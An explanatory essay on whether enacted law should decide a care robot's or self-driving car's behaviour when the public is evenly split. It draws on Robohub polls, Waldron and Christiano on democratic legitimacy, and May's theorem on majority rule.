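# Should the law decide what a robot does when the public is evenly split?

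## The problem: one machine, two equal camps

Robots that work among people sometimes have to act where human values conflict. A care robot may have to choose between a patient's health and her wishes, and a self-driving car between obeying a traffic rule and making room for an ambulance. Such a choice is a value choice if people disagree about it because they rank values differently, not because some of them lack facts. Manufacturers have to build an answer into a robot before selling it, and surveys sometimes find the public almost evenly split on what that answer should be. One proposal is to let the law decide such cases, on the grounds that a legislature has an authority to bind everyone, including those who disagree, that a manufacturer, an owner or an opinion poll lacks.

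### The care robot poll

In February 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank that studies the design and regulation of robots, polled readers of the robotics site Robohub about two imaginary patients. *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports the results from 325 responses. Emma is a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things or cook, so a robot in her home does both. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, and she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor has told him to eat healthily to lower the risk of another stroke, and he tells his robot to bring him junk food. Respondents chose whether the robot should obey never, sometimes, often or always. They answered once assuming the patient owns the robot and once assuming someone else does,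 such as a hospital or a worried relative.

Respondents' answers depended heavily on who owned the robot. More than three quarters wanted it to comply at least some of the time when the patient owned it, but fewer than half did when it had another owner. Most of the change was from "always" to "never". Almost half of those who answered "always" when the patient owned the robot switched to "never" when the owner changed, while the shares answering "sometimes" and "often" stayed roughly the same.

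The Initiative then asked directly whether the robot's decision to obey should depend on who owns it, and respondents split evenly. The write-up presents this as a contrast with the earlier answers, but the figures fit together well enough. The drop from three quarters to under half requires only somewhat more than a quarter of respondents to have changed their answer with the owner, which is fewer than the roughly half who said ownership should matter.

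Respondents also left hundreds of comments, which the Initiative sorted into three groups by attitude. Some put personal autonomy first and held that people may do what they like with their own property. Others thought a care robot exists to make the patient better. A third group wanted a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or a session in which patient and doctor go through the programming together. Everybody had read the same diagnosis and medical advice, so it is hard to see what further fact about Emma would have led the first two groups to agree.

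### Why the question cannot stay open

Human carers already disagree about this. One nurse will pour Emma the drink and another won't, so she may get different answers on different days. A robot's response depends on its software, which the maker copies to every unit of the model. One firm's decision, which perhaps nobody there recognised as a moral one, becomes the practice in thousands of homes, including those of people who would have chosen the opposite. Letting owners change the settings reduces this problem, but the robot still arrives with a default, and most likely with a short menu of options that somebody else chose.

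Leaving alcohol out of the design doesn't avoid the choice either, because a robot with no instruction about it will still give one of the two contested answers. It will fetch a bottle of whisky as it would any other object, or it will fail to handle the request and leave Emma without her drink.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such defaults arise without anyone choosing them. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, tested ten vision-language models, AI systems that take in pictures and text and that roboticists use to plan a robot's next action. They used 8,707 artificial household scenes, each with a list of plausible actions that serve different values. In one, the robot can mop a slippery hallway or comfort a woman who is crying in it. When asked only for the most appropriate action, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines and to pass over privacy. The researchers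 then told each model to put a particular value first. When that value went against the model's default, the model picked a fitting action only about one time in five, roughly as often as it would have by picking at random.

This is a multiple-choice test on generated pictures, so it can't show how a working robot would behave in Emma's kitchen. Makers also have some control over the defaults. With extra training on the same kind of scene, one small model went from 18 to 78 percent on the conflicting cases. A maker who wants a different default can probably get much closer to it, which makes it harder to treat the default as an accident.

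### What an even split shows

An even split is a division of opinion so close to half and half that neither side can claim clear public support. If the Initiative had drawn its 325 poll respondents at random from the whole population, the usual margin of sampling error, at 95 percent confidence, would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For p = 0.5 and n = 325, the margin is plus or minus 5.4 percentage points, so a result of 50 percent would fit a true figure anywhere from about 44.6 to 55.4 percent.

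A poll of this size could easily show a tie in a country that favoured one answer by 55 to 45. The margin of error is even larger for the gap between the camps. Pew Research Center explains that the margin on the difference between two shares is about twice the margin on one of them, which makes it nearly 11 points here. Shrinking the margin on a single share to one point would take about 9,600 random responses. However large the sample, it can show only that any majority must be small, not that opinion divides exactly in half.

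The 325 respondents were not a random sample. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) invited readers to fill in the poll on the page, so the sample consisted of visitors to a robotics site who chose to answer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, held in *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) that nobody can compute a valid margin of sampling error for an opt-in online poll. It later relaxed its code. Under the guidance in AAPOR (2016), a pollster may report a measure of precision for such a sample if a detailed account of the underlying statistical model comes with it, but the Initiative's write-up includes none. So 5.4 points is the margin that a random sample of that size would have had. It leaves out any bias in who chose to answer, which could be larger, and we don't know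 which way an interest in robots pushes opinion about Emma's drink. Pew Research Center gives the example of a poll with a margin of 3 points and a bias of 10, whose estimates would usually be 7 to 13 points too high.

AAPOR (2022) advises that general questions often work better before specific ones on the same subject, because the specific ones can influence the general answer. The care robot poll did the reverse, asking about Emma and Jack before the principle of ownership. The size of a camp also depends on where the analyst divides the scale. The "more than three quarters" figure combines those who would always bring the drink with those who would do so only sometimes, and a different division would have produced different camps.

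Even a reliable 50 percent split could come from two quite different publics. In one, most people are torn. *Ethics 4.0*, a study of nurses and robots whose patient refuses medication, found something like this. Participants judged the carer who respected the refusal to be more moral and warmer, and the carer who overrode it to be more competent and more trustworthy. Somebody who holds both views might answer a yes-or-no question either way. In the other public, each half is sure of its answer. The Initiative had seen that pattern in an earlier poll on self-driving cars, Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), where about half of the respondents on each side called the question easy. A compromise is more likely to succeed with the first public than with the second.

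People do not necessarily divide evenly over care robots in general. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe an earlier international focus-group study in which older people and their carers agreed that autonomy should come first, except where safety was at risk. But Emma's drinking endangers her health, so much of the difficulty in her case falls under that exception.

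### Disagreement about the answer, disagreement about who gives it

Robohub's 2014 poll on cars is also useful because it separated two questions that people often treat as one. In its scenario, a car with one passenger comes to a narrow tunnel just as a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill the passenger. Of just over 110 respondents, 64 percent wanted the car to drive on and 36 percent wanted it to swerve. When asked who should determine how the car responds, 44 percent chose the passenger, 33 percent lawmakers and 12 percent the manufacturer or designer.

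A clear majority of this group agreed on what the car should do, but there was no majority on who should decide. No respondent aged 45 or over chose lawmakers. The sample was small, self-selected and more than four fifths male. Even for a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the gap between passenger and lawmakers would be about 16 points, which is larger than the 11-point gap in the results.

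The two questions are separate for individuals too. A person may want Emma to have her drink but think parliament should decide, or may want the robot to refuse but concede that the choice is Emma's. Seen this way, the even split of 2015 was mostly about authority, because whether the owner's identity should count is a question about whose instructions the robot should follow. There was no tie over whether Emma should get the drink, at least when she owned the robot.

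A split over who should decide is harder to settle by law than a split over the drink itself. If people disagree about the drink but agree that the legislature should decide, the losers have a reason to accept its vote. But when people disagree about whether the legislature should decide at all, passing a law takes the side of those who think it should.

### Law, guidelines and legitimacy

"The law" covers rules made in different ways. In this report, enacted law means a rule that an elected legislature has passed, such as an act of parliament. A delegated rule is just as binding, but a minister or an agency makes it under a power that the legislature has granted. A robot maker must follow it even though the voters' representatives never voted on its wording. A guideline, such as an ethics commission's report, is a published recommendation that binds nobody by itself, so a robot maker may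 lawfully ignore it.

Legitimacy is the right to impose a rule on people, including those who disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is how far people accept that whoever imposed the rule had that right, and researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. The 33 percent figure for lawmakers in 2014 is a rough measure of perceived legitimacy. Neither it nor the 12 percent figure for manufacturers establishes whether either group has the right to impose a rule. Half the country may resent a rule passed by a properly elected parliament, while hardly anybody minds a default that a manufacturer had no particular right to choose for them.

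### Three things a law can do

A legislature that takes up the case of Emma's drink can require the robot to bring it or refuse, rule out some responses, or specify who decides.

The law might fix the answer by requiring care robots to bring an adult any drink that she may lawfully buy, or by forbidding them to bring alcohol to a patient whose doctor has advised against it. Every care robot in the country would then have to behave the same way, and one camp would lose outright. Such a rule is also harder to draft than it looks, because engineers have to turn it into software that can handle the fourth glass, the sherry for the trifle and the evening when Emma is already unsteady on her feet. The robot then has to follow the rule, and the models that Han and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow an instruction that conflicted with their defaults.

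The legislature would have less to settle if it only ruled out some answers. It could forbid the robot to falsely tell Emma that the bottle is empty, to hold her back physically, or to bring spirits to someone whose medicine makes alcohol dangerous. People from both camps might vote for bans like these. But the original disagreement was over whether the robot should pour the drink or politely decline, and both would remain lawful. The maker would still decide between them by setting the default.

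The remaining option is for the law to name who decides, whether that is Emma, her doctor or the owner. *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, an essay on the ethics of care, supports this kind of rule and would leave the decision to the older person when people hold equally legitimate views of what an act of care involves and nothing can resolve the difference. The respondent who wanted patient and doctor to program the robot together proposed a similar rule with two deciders. Such a law need not mention alcohol, so it also covers Jack's junk food and requests that its drafters did not foresee.

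Choosing who decides isn't neutral, though. Emma has said what she wants and her doctor has said what he advises, so a legislature that names one of them has more or less settled what happens in her house. It still hasn't imposed the same result in every house. Another patient with the same diagnosis might tell her robot in the morning, while sober, to refuse her that evening, whatever she says then. If she then orders the robot that evening to forget the instruction, a law that lets the patient decide would still have to specify which of her two instructions counts.

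## The argument that law makes the choice legitimate

Suppose a legislature takes up Emma's case and requires care robots to refuse her the drink. Emma thinks the rule is wrong, and so does half the country. Why should she accept that the legislature had the right to impose it, if she wouldn't accept the same from the company that built the robot? One answer is the legitimacy argument, according to which a robot should follow enacted law on contested value choices because citizens have an equal say in making the law. It has five steps:

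1. Whatever setting the maker chooses, it imposes one camp's values on people who reject them.
2. Reasonable people disagree about the choice, and neither camp can prove its case to the other.
3. An imposition is then legitimate only if it comes from a procedure that gives an equal say to the people it binds.
4. Legislation is such a procedure, and a firm's decision or an opinion poll is not.
5. So the robot should do what enacted law requires.

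Political philosophers developed the parts of this argument about disagreement and equal say with issues such as abortion in mind. Applying them to machines is more recent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the idea that AI systems should follow law and cites earlier proposals, including two 2016 papers by Amitai and Oren Etzioni. It also cites 2020 work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, one of its co-authors, on the underlying question of which values an AI system ought to have. Kolt and colleagues object that companies now mostly write the rules for AI systems, often out of sight and with little public input. Lawmakers in a working democracy are at least meant to act in the open and answer to the public.

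### Useful law and legitimate law

People also recommend law for reasons that have nothing to do with who made it, and that could apply even to rules nobody had voted on. Kolt and colleagues sort the case for law into four groups of reasons, one of which is legitimacy. They also argue that legal rules become more detailed as courts apply them to real disputes, that a law-abiding system would avoid harms such as fraud and hacking, and that it would lower the risk of liability for developers and users.

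The same goes for uniformity and enforcement. If every care robot in the country treats alcohol alike, patients and relatives know what to expect. But an industry standard could achieve that, and so could a military government's decree, enforced by inspections and fines. Someone who wants law only because it is uniform has no reason to object if the largest manufacturer chooses for everyone. That might be fine for deciding which side of the road to drive on, where people mostly care that everybody does the same, but Emma's two camps care which answer wins.

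A robot that always obeys the law can end up applying a stricter rule than legislators thought they were voting for. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write most laws for human beings and expect only partial enforcement, whereas a machine might comply every time. Their example is a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency, when the public and lawmakers tacitly accept that people will speed. Similarly, a parliament that forbids carers to serve alcohol against medical advice may expect nurses to overlook a drink at Christmas, but a robot that always complied would refuse to serve it.

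### Disagreement and the need for a settlement

Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that elected legislatures, not courts, should have the last word on disputed rights. He assumes that most people who disagree about rights do so reasonably and in good faith. Two people can both take free speech seriously and still disagree about whether to restrict racist speech, even when their dispute is about a central use of the right. Emma's case looks similar, because both camps can accept that adults may run their own lives and that a carer should protect a patient's health, and still disagree about the drink.

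The argument doesn't require relativism, since Waldron allows that such questions may have a true answer. He assumes only that the answer is unclear enough that a reasonable person could deny it, which is enough to explain why neither side can expect the other to give in.

Disagreement alone is no reason to legislate, though. Waldron thinks a society can happily leave some questions open, such as the meaning of *Hamlet* and the value of a life of pure contemplation. It needs a settlement only where people have to act on a common basis. Self-driving cars plainly meet that test, because they share junctions with everyone else. The care robot is a harder case, because Emma's robot could pour the drink while the one next door refuses, without either interfering with the other. The maker has to ship it with some behaviour, but the robot could simply ask the user on the first morning, though that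 option has its own problems. The claim that any setting imposes one camp's values is therefore most convincing when the robot's behaviour affects people other than its user.

When people do need to settle a disagreement, they need a procedure for doing so. Waldron, following Thomas Hobbes, requires this procedure to settle the original controversy rather than restart it. He rejects the rule that a legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights, because people disagree about which decisions violate rights. A rule that the robot follows the law unless the law is unethical would fail in the same way, because each of Emma's camps would call any law it had opposed unethical.

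People on both sides also need reasons to accept the procedure, and Waldron distinguishes reasons about its likely results from reasons about who is entitled to take part. A stranger on a bus may judge better than a parent whether the parent's child deserves punishment, but the parent is still entitled to decide. If the only reason to let parliament decide is that it will probably side with Emma's doctor, Emma's supporters have no reason to accept the procedure. They might accept a reason based on fairness or on everyone's right to have their voice counted.

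But people also disagree about procedures. In the 2014 poll on self-driving cars, more respondents wanted the passenger to decide than wanted lawmakers to. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objected to Waldron that if every disagreement needs a procedure to resolve it, a disagreement about procedures needs a further procedure, and so on without end. Waldron replies that a society has to design some procedure anyway, and that considerations such as fairness and participation become apparent only once people ask how to decide. This explains why nobody can skip the question, but someone could accept Waldron's reply and still think the passenger should decide rather than a legislature.

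### What an equal say amounts to

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) sets out the argument that people should obey a democratic law because everyone had an equal say in making it, so anyone who disobeys fails to respect the others as equals. Waldron imagines a citizen who has lost a vote and wants to know why her view didn't count for more. He would tell her that millions of people could make the same complaint, and that each of them gets the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everybody else. It is unclear whether this answer would still satisfy her if the vote was very close.

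Waldron limits majority voting to choosing general rules. He thinks it would be wrong for the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat to vote on who goes overboard, but they could fairly vote on whether to draw straws or make the oldest person leave. By the same reasoning, a legislature may vote on what care robots do for patients in Emma's position, but it shouldn't vote on what a robot does for Emma in particular.

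In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) summarises his view that people have a fundamental interest in having their judgments about justice respected, and that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. Citizens who disagree about justice can't all see this equal treatment in the content of the laws, since each thinks some laws are unjust, but they can all see it in an equal vote.

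Christiano relies on democratic decisions for disagreements about law and policy, but on liberal rights, including privacy and freedom of conscience, for disagreements about how to live one's own life. If the drink is a matter of how Emma lives, his theory counts against a law that makes her robot refuse it. If the robot belongs to a public hospital, or if the worry is about what companies may sell to frail people, the question looks more like one of policy. Supporters of legislation have to show that the question is one of policy before they appeal to everyone's equal say.

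Emma also has far more at stake in a rule about alcohol than a healthy thirty-year-old whose vote counts the same. Christiano thinks democracy particularly suits groups whose members have roughly equal stakes. But he measures those stakes across a society's whole development, including its courts, schools and public services, so unequal stakes in one issue aren't enough to defeat the case for equal votes. Emma's greater stake does give legislators a reason to hear from people like her before voting.

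Christiano has also argued that a person who disregards a democratic law treats her own judgment as superior to her fellow citizens'. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an excerpt from Jason Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, criticises this as an argument about what disobedience expresses. The criticism has some force, because anyone who holds an opinion thinks that people who disagree have got something wrong. If Emma persuades a neighbour to pour the drink that her robot must refuse, she may think the law mistaken without thinking of other voters as children.

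A manufacturer is harder to excuse on these grounds. A firm whose robots ignore a statute in ten thousand kitchens imposes its opinion on people who had a vote on the statute but have none at the firm. That is objectionable whatever the firm's conduct expresses, so the legitimacy argument doesn't need this part of Christiano's view.

### Could a survey do the same job?

People other than legislators can also ask the public what it wants. Robohub's *Survey* (2016), a call for responses by researchers Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems, recommends choosing a care robot's rules by asking patients, families, carers and health professionals what they would accept. The test case is Annie, an elderly woman living at home who refuses her medication. Her robot has to weigh its duty of care against her privacy and autonomy.

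For the results they later published, Vanderelst and Willems recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 304 who finished, they kept 223, removing those who failed a control question, shared an internet address or appeared to be outside the United States. Respondents considered twelve things the robot could do. Half concerned privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list that Annie couldn't change. The others concerned autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force.

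Respondents first ranked the actions in each list by how badly they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Their agreement was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They then marked which actions they would permit in eight versions of the story, in which Annie risked illnesses ranging from a mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness, more than 75 percent of respondents gave the same answer.

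The two researchers drew five rules from these answers. The robot should always repeat its request and should never restrain Annie. When she risks one of the three most severe conditions, it should record her refusal and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. The robot must do something if the condition is acute schizophrenia. It may not restrict her freedom for the four mildest conditions. Respondents disagreed about how far the robot could restrict her freedom in the most severe cases, and about whether it could tell anyone in the milder ones.

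Vanderelst and Willems argue that this method is legitimate because it imitates the way a democratic society reaches consensus. Their survey is only a first attempt, and some of its weaknesses are easy to fix. Nobody in the sample was older than 67, the median age was 34 and few respondents worked in health care, so the people most likely to live or work with Annie's robot were largely missing. The researchers also wanted rules that almost everyone accepted, but their 75 percent threshold allows up to a quarter of respondents to object. A larger and better-chosen sample would help with the first problem, and a higher threshold would help with the second, though it would produce fewer rules.

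Even a better survey would not settle an even split, which is where people want a decision. Vanderelst and Willems hoped that more detailed questions, or a real robot in place of an imaginary one, would bring people closer together. But in their 2016 call, they wrote that if opinions varied widely, users might have to do substantial tuning before the robot went to work. The researchers could adopt whichever answer came out slightly ahead, but then 223 people with no authority to do so would be making a rule for everyone else.

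### What a legislature adds and what it lacks

A vote in parliament produces a rule even when the country is divided, and it follows a debate. The survey respondents on Mechanical Turk answered alone and never had to meet an objection. Waldron points to the British House of Commons in the 1960s, which debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty while the public argued about the same questions. He thinks the quality of those debates refutes the claim that legislators can't handle such issues responsibly. Three famous debates don't show that a committee would give the same attention to sherry and care robots, but opponents of a proposed rule could at least suggest amendments, whereas the researchers alone chose the twelve actions in the survey.

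Voters can also remove legislators, and a later parliament can repeal what an earlier one passed. This gives Emma's side a reason to keep arguing after it loses. A manufacturer can change its software much faster than parliament can change a statute, but its customers can't vote to make it do so. They can buy another robot, if there is one that behaves differently and they can afford it. Patients who use a hospital's robot don't have that choice.

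Court review is a more disputed advantage. If parliament ordered every care robot to film its patient all day, many people would want a court to be able to stop it. Waldron opposes letting judges set aside legislation on such grounds, at least where democratic institutions work reasonably well. He observes that judges also decide by majority vote and don't represent anybody. He is more sympathetic to a British arrangement under which a court can declare that a law raises a question of rights, without overriding it.

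Christiano would accept stronger courts if they reliably struck down laws that deny people's basic equality and left other laws alone, but he isn't sure that American courts do this. The conference paper *In Defense of Judicial Review* describes a trade-off: a court that overrules parliament gives up some procedural legitimacy, and a critic has to show that better decisions don't make up for the loss. For a care robot, the trade-off seems most worthwhile when the law concerns cameras, locked doors or physical force. There is little apparent reason to expect nine judges to decide better than several hundred legislators whether a robot should pour one glass of wine.

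A legislature lacks the survey's focus. Vanderelst and Willems got an answer on each of their 96 combinations, whereas a voter in a general election has one or two votes to cover taxes, schools, defence and everything else. A government is unlikely to lose power over what a robot does with Annie's pills, and the voter's representative may never have mentioned the subject. An equal say in choosing the legislature therefore gives her only a weak, indirect say on this question, and a weaker one if parliament leaves the details to a minister or an agency.

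The two methods work better together. A legislature could use a survey of older people and carers to find out which rules hardly anybody opposes, then spend its time on the rest. This would make the debate somewhat more focused while leaving the decision with people voters can remove from office.

### Lobbying and people without a vote

Such a limited say also makes lobbying easier. A robot maker cares a great deal about a clause that may force it to redesign its product, while most voters will never hear of it. Kolt and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the law meant to control it. If the largest maker in effect drafts the statute, its old default setting becomes law, and Emma has even less chance of changing it.

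Waldron would reply that legitimacy is partly comparative. Elections and legislatures are never perfectly fair, so he asks whether they are reasonably fair and whether another available procedure would be fairer. A boardroom decision clearly wouldn't be, since the makers who might sway a legislature already have full control there. But his argument assumes that democratic institutions are in reasonably good condition, and he doesn't extend it to legislatures that are beyond repair. A parliament can be healthy in general and still let an industry write one obscure clause. The law is then little fairer than a boardroom decision, and the robot's users have good reason to press for a new vote.

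Children and foreign visitors have no vote at all, yet a rule for self-driving cars affects them as much as it affects voters. The child who fell in front of the tunnel in the 2014 poll couldn't have voted on what the car should do. On a strict reading, the legitimacy argument doesn't cover her, because it requires an equal say for the people whom a rule binds, and a traffic rule for robots binds the companies that make and run them. A foreign manufacturer may have no vote either, but it can choose not to sell its cars in that country, whereas a child can't stay clear of every road.

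None of the available procedures would give a child an equal say. She can't vote for legislators, manufacturers don't consult children, and a poll of adults leaves them out. Parents can vote with her in mind, and the law can protect some of her interests whatever the majority wants. These are reasons to think a legislature will treat her decently, but the argument was that law is legitimate because she had a part in the decision. She had none, so for people without a vote, the case for law has to rest on how well it protects them.

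Having a vote may not be enough either. Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that a democracy's authority weakens when some group becomes a persistent minority or when people lack a basic minimum. Older people probably aren't a persistent minority in this sense, because most voters expect to join them. Disabled people who depend on care from early in life are a more worrying case, because there may be too few of them ever to win a vote on the machines in their own homes.

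### When equal laws have unequal effects

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, makes the more radical objection that one of the main functions of modern law is to hide inequality and make it appear legitimate. Everyone has the same legal rights, which makes it easier to overlook how little some people can do with them. He borrows the historian R. H. Tawney's remark that a game whose rules permanently favour some players doesn't become fair just because everyone follows them.

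A law on care robots could easily give some patients control over their evenings and deny it to others. Suppose parliament decides that a robot must obey its owner. A wealthy patient can buy her own robot and have it bring her whisky, but a poor patient uses one that belongs to the hospital, so the hospital decides what she drinks. Supporters could still truthfully describe the law as a single rule for all.

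Veitch criticizes the hope that technology can reflect the moral and civic values of the people, because a society divided by wealth, race and gender has no single set of such values. This doesn't damage the legitimacy argument, which starts from the fact that people's values conflict. His doubts about democracy are more serious. States with free and regular elections also have great inequalities of wealth and political influence, and Veitch thinks this is how such states normally work. If he is right, people in these states don't have an equal say even though they have equal votes.

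His strongest example concerns marriage. Until the 1990s, English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence. Women in Britain had voted on the same terms as men since 1928, so for about sixty years wives had an equal vote but lacked one of the most basic protections. An equal say evidently doesn't guarantee equal treatment, even for half of the electorate.

Veitch's criticism doesn't show that somebody other than the legislature should choose the robot's behaviour, because the inequalities he describes are at least as great in a market, where a patient without money has no influence over the maker. The criticism is more useful as a test of particular laws. A legislature that took it seriously would ask who is likely to own the robots before giving owners the decision, and might give the decision to patients instead. Veitch expects little from such changes. He argues that law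 is losing control of autonomous AI altogether, and that it can't restrain economic power without giving up the property rights on which a capitalist economy depends. But a care robot with a known manufacturer is probably one of the easier machines for the law to control, because a regulator can order it off the market.

### Legitimate and still wrong

Waldron accepts that any procedure, including a fair vote, can produce a bad rule, and that this can leave a citizen with conflicting beliefs. She can believe that the robot ought to pour the drink, because she voted for that, and also that it ought to refuse, because the legislature decided so. The philosopher Richard Wollheim called this a paradox of democracy. Waldron thinks it arises in any political theory that has one account of what is right and another of how to decide when people disagree about it.

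Christiano limits what the losing side must accept. A democratic decision has authority because it treats people as equals, so a law that clearly violates their core democratic or liberal rights has none. He does not weigh the vote against the harm. If a legislature barred a single innocent citizen from voting in one or two elections, he thinks the law would have no authority over anyone, even though the harm might look small beside the will of a whole parliament. A law that made care robots report their patients' political opinions would presumably lack authority too. A rule about alcohol is much less likely to violate core rights, unless Emma's drinking counts as part of the private life they protect.

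Kolt and colleagues likewise hold that a well-designed AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are more hesitant about laws that only reflect or deepen existing inequality. A system that chose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law. They mention international human rights as a possible standard for deciding when domestic law has gone too far, but someone, in practice often the manufacturer, would still have to interpret that standard and build it into the robot. The exception for unjust laws therefore has to be narrow, or manufacturers will regain the power to make choices that, according to the legitimacy argument, should be left to the law.

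Their general position is that an AI system should do at least what the law requires and may have to do more to be safe and ethical. This makes sense when everyone agrees on which direction is better. If the law requires a moving robot to stop at least one metre short of a person in its path, nobody will complain about a robot that stops two metres short.

The idea of exceeding the legal minimum gives much less guidance on a value choice. Suppose the law forbids the robot to lie to Emma or restrain her, but leaves it free to pour the drink or decline. A maker who wants to do more than the law requires has to decide what that would mean. Those who put Emma's health first would have the robot refuse, and those who put her freedom first would have it pour without comment. Both would say their robot met the higher standard.

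## Does a bare majority settle anything?

Suppose 51 percent of voters want care robots to refuse Emma her drink and 49 percent want them to bring it. Parliament sides with the 51 percent, so every care robot in the country must refuse. If slightly more than one voter in a hundred had changed sides, every robot would have had to bring the drink. People turned to the law because the public was evenly split, and a critic can object that a law passed by a bare majority reflects the same split and adds a penalty for disobedience.

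Defenders of the five-step argument for law can reply that a law's legitimacy comes from citizens' equal say in making it, however small the majority. But this assumes that an equal say leads to majority rule, even when the vote is nearly tied. A mathematical proof supports that assumption, but the critic could reject the conditions it depends on.

### May's theorem and the exact tie

In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May studied groups that vote on two options. He proved that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets all four of these conditions:

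- **Decisiveness:** every possible set of votes has a definite result, which is either a win for one option or a tie.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who cast which vote. If Emma and her doctor swapped ballots, the result would stay the same.
- **Neutrality:** neither option has a head start. If every voter changed sides, the result would change too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or ahead and one more voter moves towards it, that option wins.

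The proof starts from an even split. Suppose a parliament of 100 members divides 50 to 50 over Emma's drink, and the voting rule makes refusal the winner. If all 100 members changed sides, neutrality would make pouring the winner. But the vote would still be 50 to 50, with only the names on each side changed, so by anonymity refusal should still win. Both can't be true, so under these conditions a 50 to 50 vote has to be a tie. If one member then moves from pouring to refusing, positive responsiveness means refusal must win at 51 to 49, and it must keep winning as more members join.

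Treating voters and options equally leaves an exact tie undecided, so Parliament needs something besides the votes to break it. A casting vote gives the Speaker extra weight. A rule that tied bills fail favours the existing situation, in which robots do whatever their makers programmed. A coin toss favours nobody, but it leaves the decision to chance.

The theorem also covers only two options, and some respondents to the care robot poll wanted a third, a compromise in which the robot refuses once or twice and then obeys. Voters might split into three equal groups. The first prefers refusal, then the compromise, then obedience. The second prefers the compromise, then obedience, then refusal. The third, which most dislikes a robot that argues before giving in, prefers obedience, then refusal, then the compromise. Two thirds of voters would then prefer refusal to the compromise, two thirds the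 compromise to obedience, and two thirds obedience to refusal. Whichever rule parliament passes, a majority would prefer one of the others, so the order of the votes could decide the outcome.

### Why 51 percent might be enough

One argument for majority rule is that it gives every vote equal weight. If the 49 percent got their way against the 51 percent, a vote for pouring would have counted for more than a vote for refusing. This argument is just as strong when the margin is small. Majority rule also overrules as few people as possible, but near a tie that advantage is tiny, since it overrules 49 people in every hundred instead of 51.

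Majority rule also gives no advantage to the status quo. Care robots may pour drinks today only because the largest maker shipped them that way. Anyone who says 51 percent is too few to change this is treating the maker's decision as though voters had already approved it.

A count of ballots has no sampling error, so it can identify a winner at 51 to 49, which an ordinary poll can't. But it still measures only the views of the people who voted.

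Politicians who win narrowly tend to like the idea that a bare majority settles the matter. Arnesen (2019), in *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result*, recalls that President Erdogan of Turkey defended a close referendum victory in 2017 by comparing it to football, where winning 1–0 is as good as winning 5–0. The comparison is correct about who won, but the people who object to bare majorities have to live under rules the other side preferred, which a beaten football team does not.

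### What the count leaves out

A 51 to 49 result can depend on small things, such as the weather on polling day or an unrelated scandal. The next parliament might reverse the law on Emma's drink, and the one after that might restore it. Engineers can change a robot's behaviour with an overnight update, whereas nurses need retraining, so reversals would be easier to carry out with robots, but they would still be hard on a patient who had arranged her evenings around what the robot would do. Parliaments have little time for care robots, though, so most narrowly passed laws would probably stay in place for years.

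Votes don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 percent of voters want the robot to refuse to serve the drink, and each would suffer one unit of annoyance if they lost. The other 49 percent include patients and their families, and would suffer three units each on average. Per hundred voters, a law requiring refusal would then cause 147 units of annoyance, and a law requiring the robot to serve the drink would cause 51. Majority rule would still choose the law requiring refusal. May's framework can't take strength of feeling into account, because each ballot shows only which option the voter prefers.

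A ballot doesn't show how strongly each voter feels, and if strong feelings earned extra weight, people would have reason to exaggerate. Legislatures can roughly account for strength of feeling through bargaining. A member who cares a great deal about disabled patients can support a colleague's fishing bill in return for that colleague's vote on care robots. This helps the patients only if a member cares that much about them.

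A more serious problem arises if the same people keep losing. Imagine ten robot laws, each passed by 51 percent to 49. If people's views on one law don't predict their views on the others, the average citizen gets her way on about five of the ten. If the same people are on each side every time, 49 percent of citizens lose all ten, even though each vote is just as fair in May's sense.

The minority here is almost half the country, much larger than the groups that Christiano's worry about persistent minorities usually brings to mind. The camps probably overlap somewhat from case to case, because a person who puts autonomy first in Emma's case will probably do so for Jack's junk food. A single poll on one robot can't show how much they overlap across very different kinds of robots, such as care robots and cars.

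### Requiring more than a majority

One response is to require a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half, before a law can take effect. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and 59 of 100 members vote to make care robots refuse to pour drinks. The bill fails and the robots keep pouring, as the other 41 members wanted. The supermajority rule violates neutrality because changing the default takes 60 votes, while keeping it takes only 41.

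A version that looks fairer would require 60 percent of the vote for either answer and otherwise declare no result. This restores neutrality but gives up positive responsiveness, because one more vote no longer breaks a 50-50 tie. In an evenly split country, neither side gets near 60 percent, so the robot would again follow its maker's default in exactly the cases people wanted the law to settle.

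Supermajorities make more sense when a mistake in one direction is much worse than a mistake in the other. A legislature that wrongly forbids armed police robots can change its mind next year, but if it wrongly allows them and a robot kills someone, no later vote can undo the death. A country might reasonably ban the weapon until there is broad agreement to allow it. Constitutions similarly protect some rights from ordinary majorities. For a glass of wine, it is harder to say which mistake is worse, since the two camps disagree about that.

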